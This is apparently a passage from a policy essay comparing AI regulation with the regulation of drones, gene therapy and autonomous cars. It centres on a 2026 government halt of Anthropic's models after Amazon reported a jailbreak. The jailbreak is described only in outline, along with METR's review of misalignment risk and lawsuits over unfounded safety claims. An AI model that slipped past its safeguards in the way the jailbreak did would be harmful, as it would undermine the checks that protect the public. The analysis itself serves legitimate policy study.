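The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. Officials regularly send such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere. It is also unclear whether answering a foreign customer's question counts as an export, an issue the Harvard Law Review covers in *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote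 access, which suggests its members doubted existing law covered it. The FAA's authority for its 2007 ban on commercial drone flights was similarly doubtful.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could help make a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. The company reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

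On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for research.

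A short pause for Fable 5 was defensible given what officials knew on 12 June. A credible company had shown them a hole in the safeguards, and they couldn't yet tell how large it was. But the order went much further. It also covered Mythos 5 and, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out, cut allied governments off from a model they might need for their own security.

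The government also did not plan to restrict other models with similar abilities, according to Rozenshtein. By contrast, after Jesse Gelsinger's death the FDA also stopped two Schering-Plough trials that used a similar method. If Anthropic's tests are right, consistent treatment would have meant restricting many models or none. The government's motive is also hard to judge because of its earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February it had ordered its agencies to stop using Claude because Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. Based on later evidence, much of it from Anthropic, the June order was probably an overreaction, though a short one.

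The product returned about as fast as Elevidys did after its 2025 pause. In both cases the company could limit the risk quickly, and users wanted the product back. The procedure was worse than in the Cruise suspension, where California's DMV published its reasons and the company could ask for a hearing. The Commerce letter became public only because Bloomberg printed it four days later.

Anthropic's record of self-regulation did not protect it from the order. The company had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch and had voluntarily kept Mythos 5 from the public. The forestalling model, in which voluntary measures reduce the demand for rules, predicts a gentler response. Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by "fear mongering" about AI. The quarrel over military use is at least as likely an explanation,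 and one episode isn't enough to tell which is right.

The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received one. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration approved a wider launch about two weeks later. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, Arizona's order to Uber did not restrict Waymo.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that model releases now need government approval in practice, although the president's executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing. The centre often criticises the administration, but the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, also called the June directive a mandatory preclearance regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that officials had no testing process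 or agreed threshold for deciding whether a model was too dangerous.

In August the administration finished its "voluntary framework" for new models but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why the group Protect Democracy is suing to see it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still could not establish, among other things, which models the framework covers. Even some in the industry now miss the previous administration's rules, according to *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026).

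### Safety promises and binding rules

Anthropic is not the only developer with a safety framework, and several governments have now made such frameworks compulsory.

| Measure | Main duty | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards | The company |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Nobody |
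| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Document models; test the most capable, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | European Commission |
| US federal framework | Unpublished; early government access to models | Federal government, in practice |

SB 53 followed the failure of a stricter bill, SB 1047. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 but said it would have preferred a federal bill. Like the crash-reporting order in the Cruise case, SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information, and a company that violates it faces a fine of up to $1 million. The European law goes further by letting the Commission order a developer to restrict or recall a model.

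Outside evaluators check some of what developers say. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements that let federal scientists examine Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, without requiring them to publish anything. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Publishing that criticism makes METR more useful to outsiders than INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspectorate, which keeps its ratings secret. But INPO had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, and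 METR has no similar backing.

Safety promises can also become evidence against the firms that make them. The main charge in the eight state lawsuits is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix list the states' examples, including a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say OpenAI did not keep, and the company's ratings of its app as suitable at ages 12 and 13. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

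The Federal Trade Commission, which can punish deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly asked for records of safety incidents and safeguards. Enforcing voluntary promises makes them more credible, but it also gives firms a reason to make fewer of them. A law that requires every large developer to publish a framework removes the option of staying silent.

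Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. None is likely to pass before this Congress ends in January, and the sponsors would then have to start again.

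### What carries over, and where AI differs

Regulators in the older industries could usually learn from a death before deciding how strict to be. They waited for evidence about Gelsinger's virus and Uber's software, and few people died in the meantime. That approach fails if the first serious accident kills thousands. The closest precedent for acting in advance is the rule keeping drones away from airports, which guards against a rare but terrible collision. Amodei's four risks belong in the same category, and the case for advance rules is strongest there. Bad advice from chatbots harms people one at a time, so officials can tighten the rules as reports come in.

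Halts worked best when officials could separate the dangerous use from the rest. The FDA kept Elevidys available to patients who could walk and withdrew it from those at greater risk. The uses of a general-purpose model are harder to separate. The June 2026 order targeted hacking, but it also stopped people from using Fable 5 to summarise documents. Anthropic's fix shows that some separation is possible, since its filter sends one kind of request to a weaker model. A regulator could ask for such a filter instead of a withdrawal if its staff could test whether the filter worked.

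Cruise stopped its cars within days and Anthropic switched off its models within hours, but a developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point about export controls. The retroviral gene therapy trials faced a similar problem because doctors couldn't remove the inserted genes from the children who had received them. The FDA could only check before the next patient was treated. Rules for open models likewise have to apply before publication, yet the federal framework leaves these models out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

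Penn and Cruise lost their programmes after leaving out important facts, which suggests that developers should report incidents promptly and fully. An AI developer may be open and still not know why its model misbehaved, so reports should not wait for proof of cause, but they need enough detail to be useful later. The FDA's ephedra reports often omitted the dose, and an AI report that omitted the model version, the safeguards in use or the full conversation would be just as weak. SB 53 also leaves a gap because it defines critical incidents mainly in terms of catastrophes, stolen weights and loss of control. A suicide after months of conversation would not normally count.

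Slow rules do more harm in a fast-moving field. The FAA took nine years to replace its ban on commercial drones, but drones in 2016 were still the same kind of machine as in 2012. On one test of real coding problems, the best AI score rose from about 2 per cent to 49 per cent between October 2023 and October 2024. A law that names particular abilities would be out of date before it took effect. Congress could instead give an agency the power to update its tests and pause a model, as the FDA can pause a clinical trial. The June order shows why that power should come with published criteria and a right of appeal.

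Halts do more harm when countries are competing. Gene therapy trials don't seem to have moved abroad after 1999, but American farmers fell far behind Asian ones in using drones, partly because of the FAA. AI customers can switch much faster than farmers can. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, Chinese open models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Developers who use OpenRouter are unusually willing to switch models, and price probably explains most of the change, so the figures are better evidence that customers can switch to Chinese models than that regulation made them do so.

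Governments know this, and it affects how long they will keep a leading model off the market. Rozenshtein thought in June that officials wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American industry. Officials would face the same pressure after a real accident, when engineers might need months to find the cause.
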